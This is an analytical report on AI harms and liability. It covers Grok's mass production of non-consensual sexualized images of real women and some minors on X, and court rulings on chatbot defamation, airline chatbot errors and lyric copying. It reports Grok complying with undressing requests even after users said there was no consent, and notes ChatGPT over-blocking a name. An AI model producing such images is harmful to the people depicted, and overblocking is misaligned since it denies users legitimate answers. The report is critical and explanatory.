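A malicious user needs less patience with pictures, because a model that agrees to undress somebody in a photo will often do it at the first request. This happened on a huge scale on the social network X around New Year 2026. Users could tag Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, in a reply to a photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in the thread.

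On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

*Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's (2026) report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. At least a quarter asked for an image, and common words in those requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". Bouchaud also collected 20,000 of Grok's images and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, mostly women. Only 6% showed recognizable public figures, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users.

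Some of the people pictured were children. In several cases, a teenager had posted a photo of herself and asked Grok for something innocent, such as a picture of her as a ballerina. Strangers then asked for sexualized versions in the replies, and Grok made them. Both requests used the same photo, but the teenager would have wanted to discard a sexual picture, while the strangers had requested one. Bariach and colleagues describe this difference between harmless and harmful prompts.

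The Guardian reported on a sample of about 500 posts collected by a researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three-quarters requested images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added without their consent. Users also coached one another on prompts and suggested new versions of pictures that Grok had already posted. When users were dissatisfied with a picture, they requested another, and the first one generally stayed online.

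### How many images were there?

The two main estimates come from different samples. Conger and colleagues, reporters at The New York Times, used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7. They checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

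The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. Its AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them as sexualized, 101 of which probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That scales up to about three million sexualized images, including 23,000 of children.

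CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images counts people in swimwear or underwear, and may include images made with consent. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH didn't assess whether the people shown had agreed to the edits, and some had presumably asked for pictures of themselves. The estimate of about 23,000 images of children is based on only 101 images in the sample, so chance alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but the sample doesn't support that minimum, and a picture of a child in swimwear doesn't always meet the legal definition.

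A third count is on a similar scale. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. The Times's estimate works out to 200,000 a day and CCDH's to about 270,000.

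### What happens when the first draft is public?

An ordinary image generator shows a picture first to the person who asked for it. That person can feel ashamed and close the window before anyone else sees it. Grok posted its pictures directly in the thread, where the woman in the photo and everyone else reading could see them as soon as the user did. Harm that would normally follow a decision to share (H) therefore came before the user could make that decision (G). A user who immediately regretted the request could only try to limit how many people saw the picture.

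A preview with a "post" button would have given users back the chance to review the output before posting it. This would have helped users whose harmless requests went wrong, and might have made a few others reconsider. But most people in the Dublin sample got exactly what they had asked for and would have posted it anyway.

One woman wanted to discard a sexualized image of herself but couldn't, because it belonged to Grok's account. She had to ask, writing "Immediately delete this" on January 5. When Bouchaud collected the data on January 2, most of the images were still online, although Grok's account had publicly acknowledged the abuse.

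X could have given her more control before the picture existed. In Bouchaud's sample, about 93% of posts mentioning Grok were replies to someone else's post. If Grok had edited a photo only when the person who posted it asked, a stranger couldn't have altered it in the replies. The stranger could still have saved the photo and posted it again, but that takes longer and puts it on the stranger's own account. The rule would also have blocked harmless jokes between friends, but that seems a small loss.

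Public posting at least let people outside the company count the images, which they can't do for pictures made privately in Grok's app.

### What X and the regulators did

X first responded in early January by threatening consequences for anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The usual argument that users can discard bad output would not apply here, because these users wanted it, but X's response likewise leaves users responsible for preventing the harm.

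On January 8, X let only paying users create images through Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14, it restricted the feature further and said nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover the separate Grok app, which reportedly still undressed real people in photos, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

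The problem continued after those changes. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI images still on Grok's platform. Reuters reported that Grok would make sexualized pictures even when users told it that the people in them hadn't consented. These users had stated the problem outright, unlike users whose politely phrased requests might get past a filter that looks only for dangerous words.

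Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. But by January 19, the American government had done little to restrict the tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok's Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026).

The British investigation, which the communications regulator Ofcom began in January, is still open, and Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that in October the investigation moved to the phase where Ofcom decides whether X met its legal duties. Ofcom had also found that some users could reach pornography without an age check. X fixed that, so the rest of the investigation concerns illegal content and how X handles complaints.

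In early December, the European Commission was also still investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or closely connected to it, so X should have assessed it. If a company leaves its image generator out of the assessment, it will not identify possible misuse before it happens.

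### When does the wrong begin?

Laws in England, the EU and the United States locate the wrong at different moments.

In England and Wales, it is a crime to request a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to make one, unless the person reasonably believed that the adult consented. The request is an offence even if nobody makes the image. Parliament created these two offences in 2025, but they took effect in February 2026, after the worst of the Grok episode. Sharing such images was already a crime.

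The new ban in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) falls mainly on providers. It has applied since December 2, 2026, and covers systems that make child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without much technical skill.

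The introductory notes to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) list safeguards that could count, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. The list doesn't include the user's ability to delete the picture. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

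The ban also covers people who use a system in order to make such material, but not those who get it by accident. It calls the users it covers "deployers", a term that elsewhere in the AI Act excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Most of the people who prompted Grok therefore seem to fall outside the ban, which leaves them to national criminal law.

The American TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 applies when an image is published. It criminalizes knowingly publishing an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including a realistic AI-generated image, or threatening to do so. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown.

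A man uploads a photo of a colleague to an app, asks for a realistic nude, looks at it and deletes it. The table shows how these laws would treat him and the app.

| Law | The man | The app's provider |
|---|---|---|
| English creation and request offences | Commits an offence by asking, and again by making the image | Not the target of these offences |
| EU ban | Probably not covered, as a private user | Breaks the law if it lacked reasonable safeguards |
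| TAKE IT DOWN Act | No offence unless he publishes or threatens to publish | No duty to remove anything, because nothing is online |

In England, a user who wanted an illegal image can't undo the offence by deleting it, however quickly he does so. The law does have defences to possession, but they are for people who promptly destroy an image they never wanted.

Many of Grok's pictures might fall outside both the EU ban and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The EU ban on images of adults excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show no intimate parts or sexual activity, and the American law has a similar limit. If a stranger edits a woman's picture to put her in a bikini without her consent, she may get no help from either law. Legislators had to set some limit, because a ban on all images of people in revealing clothes would also affect shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually. The Commission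 is consulting on guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

A deadline for removal also does little against a fast generator. At the rate Oh counted, Grok could have posted about 320,000 more images in the 48 hours allowed for removing the first. And each woman would have had to find and report her own picture.

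Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, also criticize the EU's older rules for acting only after the harm and depending on victims to find the images. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 46 women and four men "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Only eight of the 50 had fake images online. Another 22 had pages showing their biography or portrait beside a link to an app for making such images. Those pages encourage visitors to create a fake, so a takedown rule that applies only once a fake appears comes too late.

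Shultz and colleagues want duties for app stores, payment companies and website hosts as well. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules before it has enforced its existing ones. Both may be right, because the Digital Services Act's strictest duties cover X but not the small, often foreign sites where Shultz and colleagues say most of the harm occurs.

### Should it be a crime if nobody else sees the image?

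Bariach and colleagues attribute most of the harm from sexual images of real people to distribution, which is an argument against punishing people who only create them in private. They cite research on people who had trouble at work or in finding a job after someone put their likeness into sexual images, and an employer can only react to an image that has been shared. People have also always been free to imagine a colleague naked, and few would want the police to seize a crude sketch of one.

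Enforcement is a serious problem too. The police can rarely discover an unshared image without searching someone's devices or getting their prompts from a provider. Requiring providers to look for such images would expose many innocent users' chats. The offences might also apply to many teenagers, who may not understand how much harm they could do. If making an image carried the same penalty as sharing it, someone who had already made one would have less reason not to share it.

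On the other hand, the woman in the picture may feel violated even if only one person has seen it. If she finds it on a colleague's laptop, knowing that he never sent it to anyone won't comfort her much, and she still has to work with him. The EU regulation describes non-consensual intimate material as sexual violence and abuse. A pencil sketch is a poor comparison because the picture looks like a photograph, and other people may believe it is real if it gets out.

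A private image of a woman may well get out. The man who has it can change his mind about keeping it private, lose his phone or use the picture as a threat after an argument, and she can't protect herself from an image she doesn't know about. If one in 100 such images leaked, a million of them would produce 10,000 victims of publication. A law that applies only once an image is published can't recall the copies, though it can punish someone.

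Making it an offence to request such images also gives the police something they can prove. It may be hard to show who made or first shared a picture posted by an anonymous account, but a typed request to undress a named woman is fairly clear evidence of what the person wanted. The offence applies even when the system refuses, so a user can't keep trying different wordings until one gets through without risking prosecution.

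The case for making private creation an offence seems stronger for realistic sexual images than for other fakes, provided accidental creation is exempt and the penalty is lower than for sharing. Such an offence would be a weak reason to scan everyone's chats, since a provider can refuse the request without reporting anybody. Refusal also prevents the image from existing, which helps the person depicted more than a prosecution would.

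But refusal works only when a provider controls the system. Someone who runs an image model on his own laptop, as Steven Anderegg allegedly did, can remove its safeguards and generate pictures without any company seeing the prompts. Criminal law may then be the only deterrent, and he will usually face prosecution only after he has shown a picture to someone else.

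## Does the user's chance to check free the provider from liability?

Most users who get a false accusation about someone from a chatbot or a search summary had only typed a name or asked for a document to be summarized. The person accused may not know it happened. In 2025 and 2026, courts in Georgia and Munich decided whether a provider is liable for such an accusation when the reader could have checked it. OpenAI won in Georgia, and Google lost in Munich.

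### The journalist who checked

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The summary included an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. He had also seen OpenAI's warnings, and the version he used had training data that predated the lawsuit. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation anyway.

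In May 2025, the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. One was that the output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would not have taken it as fact without trying to verify it.

Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a chatbot it knew would invent things. The court replied that this would be strict liability, which makes a company liable for every mistake, however careful it has been. Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce such errors industry-leading, and Walters didn't challenge that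 evidence.

The remaining ground was damages. Walters admitted he had suffered no loss, and he couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't requested a retraction, as required.

| Ground for OpenAI's win | If Riehl had believed the accusation |
|---|---|
| No defamatory meaning | Much weaker |
| No fault | Unchanged |
| No damages | Would depend on what Riehl did next |

So OpenAI would probably have won against Walters even if Riehl had believed every word. But the court counted OpenAI's warnings to users as part of the care the company took, so the idea that users should check the output had some influence on the question of fault too.

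Other readers have less reason to check than Riehl did. Suppose an employer with 50 applicants asks a chatbot about one of them and reads about an invented conviction. The employer can move on to the next applicant. Checking would take time and mostly benefit the applicant, who will never find out why the job went to someone else.

Goldman, a law professor who thought Walters's case was terrible, notes that if general warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such lawsuits. Inforrm (2026), a British media-law blog, suggests that the court's view of the reader may become harder to defend as people trust AI more. Many of Tao and colleagues' students accepted every suggestion despite a note about mistakes, so that view already looks doubtful, and a disclaimer is poor evidence of what readers believed.

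Goldman also questions using industry standards to judge fault. OpenAI is large enough to more or less set the standard, so it will probably always meet it, while a smaller company may not.

In England, Walters might have lost for a different reason. A claimant there has to show that the statement caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to, which is difficult if only one person read it and that person didn't believe it.

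### The publishers Google mixed up with other companies

The Munich case began when Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to a search for a local publishing house. On January 20, 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It also described subscription traps and ignored letters, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

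Google's system had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A similar overview appeared on February 10. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

At the hearing in April, Google argued that users could follow the links to check the summary and knew not to trust AI blindly. Munich Regional Court I (2026) accepted that this might be true but held that the chance to refute a statement through research "does not generally relieve one of liability for that statement".

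The judges relied on a rule from German press law about people who read only a magazine's cover. If a headline makes sense by itself, the publisher is liable for its content, even if the article inside corrects it. German courts have also applied this rule to short website teasers. The judges thought an AI Overview was similar because it gave a complete answer with no hint that it might be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it. The low click rates reported earlier support this view of how people read.

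A provider could respond by adding a clear warning to each summary, but the judges also remarked that the feature would be much less useful if everyone considered it unreliable and had to check all the links. Google defended the overview as a way to save people time, and users would save very little time if they had to open every source.

Checking the links might not have exposed the mistake. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies. The first was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers. A careful reader might have noticed that the names didn't match. But the overview also included an invented claim that the publisher often changed its name to make itself harder to identify, which would have seemed to explain the mismatch.

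The judges also considered who else the publishers could sue. The owners of the linked websites hadn't made the false statements, so a court couldn't order them to stop. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could leave up any falsehood that took some work to disprove, and the people harmed would have no adequate legal protection. The judges treated this gap as another reason to hold Google directly responsible.

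### What did the publishers win and lose?

On May 28, 2026, the court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google also has to pay 80% of the court costs.

The claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices counted as an opinion, which German law normally protects even when it is harsh or unreasonable. Google lost on this point mainly because the opinion rested on a connection that didn't exist. The judges also gave an AI's opinion less weight than a person's, because an algorithm produced it and it didn't express anyone's conviction.

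The publishers failed on two points. They couldn't stop Google from saying that they worked with a debt collection agency, because the judges didn't think the claim was damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false.

They also wanted the court to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a dubious way. The judges said that neither overview contained it and that Google wasn't responsible for conclusions readers drew themselves. This is puzzling, since the first overview, reproduced in the official German text (LG München I, 2026), ends by telling readers to be extremely careful with the publisher because this is a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. The judges may have thought the sentence described the scheme and not the publisher, but few readers would make that distinction.

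The ruling is preliminary. The judges decided on sworn statements and documents after one hearing, without a full trial, and awarded no damages. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026), but no decision on an appeal seems to have come out by early December. In another statement, quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify".

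### Why the autocomplete rule didn't apply

In 2013, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on Google autocomplete suggestions that linked a businessman's name with "Scientology" and "fraud". *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in WILMap, Stanford's database of internet-liability law, reports that the court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because its program created them from what people had searched for. Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance, but once it knew of a violation, it had to remove the suggestion and take special care to protect the same person from further violations.

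In 2018, the same court gave Google more protection for ordinary search links. People can't use the internet without search engines, and a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it can't easily investigate the pages' claims.

| What Google shows | Whose content is it? | When must Google act? |
|---|---|---|
| Search links (2018) | The linked website's | After notice of an obvious violation |
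| Autocomplete suggestions (2013) | Google's | After notice of a violation |
| AI Overviews (Munich, 2026) | Google's | Possibly only after notice, but the violation needn't be obvious |

Google wanted the Munich judges to treat AI Overviews in the same way. They refused because an overview answers a question, whereas autocomplete only suggests one. Someone who sees a company's name next to "scam" may wonder whether the company is honest, but a "Yes" in an overview tells them that it isn't. Google can also check an overview against its source pages without contacting anyone, and people don't need overviews to search the web.

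The Munich ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. The judges said it might be worth considering a duty to check that arises only after someone complains, but they didn't have to decide because the publishers had complained twice. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that for search companies the duty to investigate complaints may matter more than whose words the overview contains.

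### Do the two rulings conflict?

The Munich and Georgia courts mostly decided different questions. Walters, in the Georgia case, wanted money, so he had to show fault and a legal basis for damages. The publishers in Munich wanted Google to stop repeating false statements, which a German court can order without finding anyone at fault. It costs a provider less to stop repeating one false statement than to pay for every false statement it has ever made, so a court can reasonably require less proof before ordering a provider to stop.

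The Georgia court also considered a reader who knew a lot about the subject and about ChatGPT, while the Munich court considered anyone who might search for the publisher. The Munich court's approach suits a public search engine better. If 999 people check a false summary and one cancels an order, the publisher has still lost a customer. Many of those 999 will also have spent time on an error that Google could have fixed for all of them.

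Courts disagree about whether telling people to check protects the provider. In Georgia, the court relied partly on OpenAI's disclaimers to find that a reasonable reader wouldn't have taken the accusation as fact. In Munich, the judges assumed that users might well know they should check, but still held Google responsible.

### What have other German courts decided?

A court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling in September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a senior hospital doctor who learned from a colleague that Google's AI Mode, a chat-style search, described him as suspended by his employer, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment disputes. All of this was about another former professor.

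The doctor wrote to Google the same day. Google said it would take no action, and it still did not act after a lawyer's warning in September. Less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the problem, the court ordered Google to stop. The court added that if Google had asked its own AI about his objections, it would have found that the statements were false. That sounds plausible for a simple case of mistaken identity, though the same system had made the original mistake.

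The doctor found out only because a colleague happened to search for his name with the German word for suspension. AI answers change from one search to the next, so people can't reliably monitor what a system generates about them. If a provider has to act only after a complaint, people who never discover the problem aren't protected.

In June 2026, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court decided a trademark case in Google's favour. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews that named its products and linked to cheaper imitations. According to LG Berlin II (2026), the company argued that Google controlled the algorithms and was therefore creating its own new content. The court disagreed. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court thought users would see the text as a summary of other websites and know that Google doesn't sell perfume.

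Grünecker thinks the Berlin and Munich rulings view AI search in markedly different ways and finds Berlin's view more realistic, while SKW Schwarz thinks the rulings don't necessarily contradict each other. SKW Schwarz's reading seems better. In Berlin, every statement linked to a search result that supported it, so a user who checked would have found the source, whereas in Munich the worst claims had no source. The legal questions also differed, since Google can be responsible for a false sentence about a perfume company without using the company's trademark to sell anything.

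A plaintiff also has to show that the summary is wrong. PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the summary was not false.

### American and Canadian cases still to come

In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck continue his defamation suit against Google. Starbuck alleges that the chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Judge Meghan Adams called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary principles.

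Nobody has yet decided whether Starbuck's claims are true or whether Google is liable. He alleges, among other things, that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot's own output. If that output can include false accusations of crimes, it could also include a false explanation for them, but Adams declined to dismiss the theory before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

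A case in Ontario may be a better test of what happens when readers believe a false summary. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that Google's AI summary falsely identified the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac as a sex offender. His lawsuit is ongoing. If a concert organizer believes such a summary and books another musician, the rejected musician loses a fee and perhaps much more, while the organizer loses nothing.

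### Does a customer have to check the airline's other page?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the person who relied on the chatbot was the one who lost money. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to a page on the same website, which said that the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, and Air Canada refused to pay him the reduction.

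The right answer was one click away on Air Canada's website, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have found it there. But the small-claims tribunal in British Columbia saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website is right and another is wrong. It also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so the airline had to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

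The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was small. But the reasoning is persuasive wherever a company uses a chatbot to tell customers about its own prices or rules. Air Canada wrote the policy and could test the chatbot against it once for everybody, whereas each customer would have had to suspect a mistake and then check separately. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot asked about an airline's fares, because the customer knows the airline hasn't approved the answer.

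### Who answers for copied song lyrics?

Copyright cases raise a similar question about who is responsible for an output. In November 2025, another chamber of the Munich court decided a case against OpenAI brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs when people simply asked for them. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the results because they wrote the prompts.

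The court held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data and run the models, and so controlled what happened. A simple request for a song's lyrics didn't shift that control to the user. The judges accepted that the answer could be different if a user deliberately provoked the output. Someone who spends an hour tricking a chatbot into printing a protected text has done much more to cause the copying than someone who simply asks for the lyrics.

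In LG München I (2025), the court ordered OpenAI to compensate GEMA for its losses and allowed GEMA to announce the ruling in a national newspaper at OpenAI's expense. GEMA lost part of its case and has to pay 20% of the costs. The case has gone to a higher court in Munich.

The copying took place when the system produced the text, so it made no difference whether the user kept the lyrics. The court also found that the model itself contained copies of them. The user can't undo either kind of copying by discarding the output, so most of the songwriters' loss is part of G, the harm before the decision.

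### Is a warning enough if a safer design exists?

Makers of physical products have argued for decades that a user who ignores a warning is solely to blame for the harm that follows. American law once gave this argument some support. In 1965, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the law, wrote that a seller could assume people would read and follow a warning, and that a product was not defective if it was safe for anyone who did.

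The institute rejected that view in its 1998 summary of product liability. If a manufacturer can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design, a warning that leaves much of the danger in place isn't enough. For example, a company that can fit a guard to a saw for a few dollars can't leave it off and rely on a warning. The institute reasoned that warnings may not reach people, and that those they do reach may be inattentive or have too little reason to act. This reasoning would also apply to the users in this report's experiments.

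Warnings are still needed because some dangers remain after every reasonable change. A knife has to be sharp, and a system that writes fiction has to be able to write things that aren't true. The test under the rule is whether the provider had a reasonable alternative. The filter that compares suggested code with public code is one, but nobody has a filter that catches every false sentence as easily.

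American courts may decide that an AI's words aren't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. But it accepted that other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, since a pilot uses them more like a compass than a book. An AI answer about mushrooms could be compared to either the encyclopedia or the chart. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, the judge let product claims about the app's design proceed, but not claims about the ideas it expressed.

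#### Doctors as the last check

Under product law's "learned intermediary" rule, which most American states follow, a prescription drug manufacturer can normally warn the doctor instead of the patient, and rely on the doctor to decide whether the drug suits that patient. This looks like a good precedent for AI providers, because the law accepts a human check between the product and the person it might injure.

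But the rule depends on who does the checking. A doctor has years of training, knows the patient's history and can lose a licence for carelessness. The patient can't get the drug without going through the doctor. The company must also adequately warn the doctor about specific risks, and a leaflet stating only that drugs can have side effects wouldn't qualify. Courts have made exceptions when the doctor's judgement plays little part, as in some mass vaccination programmes.

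A radiologist who uses AI to examine scans is in much the same position as that doctor. A professional developer who reviews suggested code is too, though less clearly. A patient who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain isn't, because they are doing the doctor's job without the doctor's knowledge, and "AI can make mistakes" doesn't tell them which mistake to look for. Even for professionals, the comparison has limits, because training doesn't guarantee that they will notice the relevant faults. Nobody in Mousavi and colleagues' experiment, for example, wrote a fully secure program.

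#### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for certain injuries caused by defects, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. According to the directive's introductory notes, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

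Three other rules bear directly on the user's role:

- A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a term like OpenAI's "sole risk" wouldn't defeat such a claim.
- If the injured person was also at fault, a court can reduce the compensation or refuse it.
- If somebody else was also at fault, the injured person can still claim the full amount from the manufacturer.

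Suppose a defective AI system recommends a dangerous dose, and a nurse carelessly gives it to a patient without checking. The nurse's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. But if a man using the system himself takes a dose he could easily have recognized as absurd, his carelessness may reduce his compensation. Users therefore have some responsibility to protect themselves, but their failure to check doesn't reduce what third parties can recover.

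The directive is much less helpful for most of the harms in this report. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. An agent that deletes someone's family photos could fall under it. The Munich publishers couldn't have used it, because it doesn't cover damage to reputation and only individuals can claim. The introductory notes also exclude information itself, such as the content of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a fault in the software or just bad information.

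### Could liability make these systems impossible to offer?

The Georgia court gave the strongest objection to liability for every mistake. A language model will sometimes be wrong however hard its developer tries. If the developer had to pay each time, the court reasoned, it "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all". Users would then lose the model's correct answers too.

The number of errors makes this a serious concern. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on more than five trillion searches a year and an error rate of about 10%. That figure assumes every search produces a summary. Only about 18% did in the Pew data from March 2025, which would lower the estimate to roughly 2,900 a second, still about ten million an hour. Most of these mistakes defame nobody, but a provider can't tell in advance which ones will defame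 someone.

An invented example shows when the objection holds. Suppose a provider answers a billion questions about people each year and earns one cent from each. One answer in a million does $20,000 of damage to someone's reputation. Full liability would cost the provider $20 million a year, or two cents per answer, so it would stop answering such questions. If each answer is worth ten cents to the user, society as a whole would be worse off. But if a check costing $3 million a year could prevent three-quarters of the damage, the provider's total cost would fall to $8 million, or 0.8 cents per answer, so it would add the check and keep answering.

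Strict liability may lead the provider to improve a system or close it down, depending on what a check costs and how much of the system's value the provider earns. A negligence rule could also lead the provider to introduce the check, without making it pay for mistakes that nobody could reasonably have prevented. But under that rule the injured person has to identify the missing precaution, and Walters, who had no access to OpenAI's engineering except through the lawsuit, failed to do so.

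Google told the Munich judges that liability would make AI search impossible. The judges replied that Google had neither explained nor substantiated this, and that people could search without AI Overviews. The ruling was also much narrower than the rule that worried the Georgia court. Google has to stop making particular statements about particular companies, and German courts fine a company for breaking such an order only if the company was at fault. This is still a burden, because a model may produce the same falsehood in new words, but it is much smaller than the burden of paying for every error.

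A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their mistakes, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason to treat it better for using a machine. They are "OK with this outcome" if some products can't survive on those terms. Their argument is fair when a company replaces a doctor or lawyer with something worse to save money, but it is less convincing for a free tool that answers questions nobody would have paid a person to answer.

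Grünecker raises a different worry, that providers would protect themselves by blocking too much. There is some evidence for this. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose a bribery scandal. ChatGPT had falsely described him as guilty in it. Blocking his name stopped the false story, but also stopped ChatGPT from telling the true one or saying anything about anyone else called Brian Hood.

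Companies could also complain to providers to get deserved criticism removed. Google showed the Munich judges real reviews from customers complaining about late deliveries and poor service. The judges answered that anonymous reviews prove nothing and that Google had to prove the damaging facts it stated. That is reasonable when an overview presents a customer's complaint as fact. But a provider that fears fines might also remove a useful and accurate summary, such as one that attributes reports of late deliveries to several customers and links to their reviews.

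A duty to investigate complaints avoids much of this. Of the ten million wrong answers an hour, the provider has to check only those that someone has shown to be false and damaging, and it can compare them with its sources. The Aachen doctor explained the mix-up to Google on the day he discovered it, and checking his complaint would have taken far less effort than defending the lawsuit.
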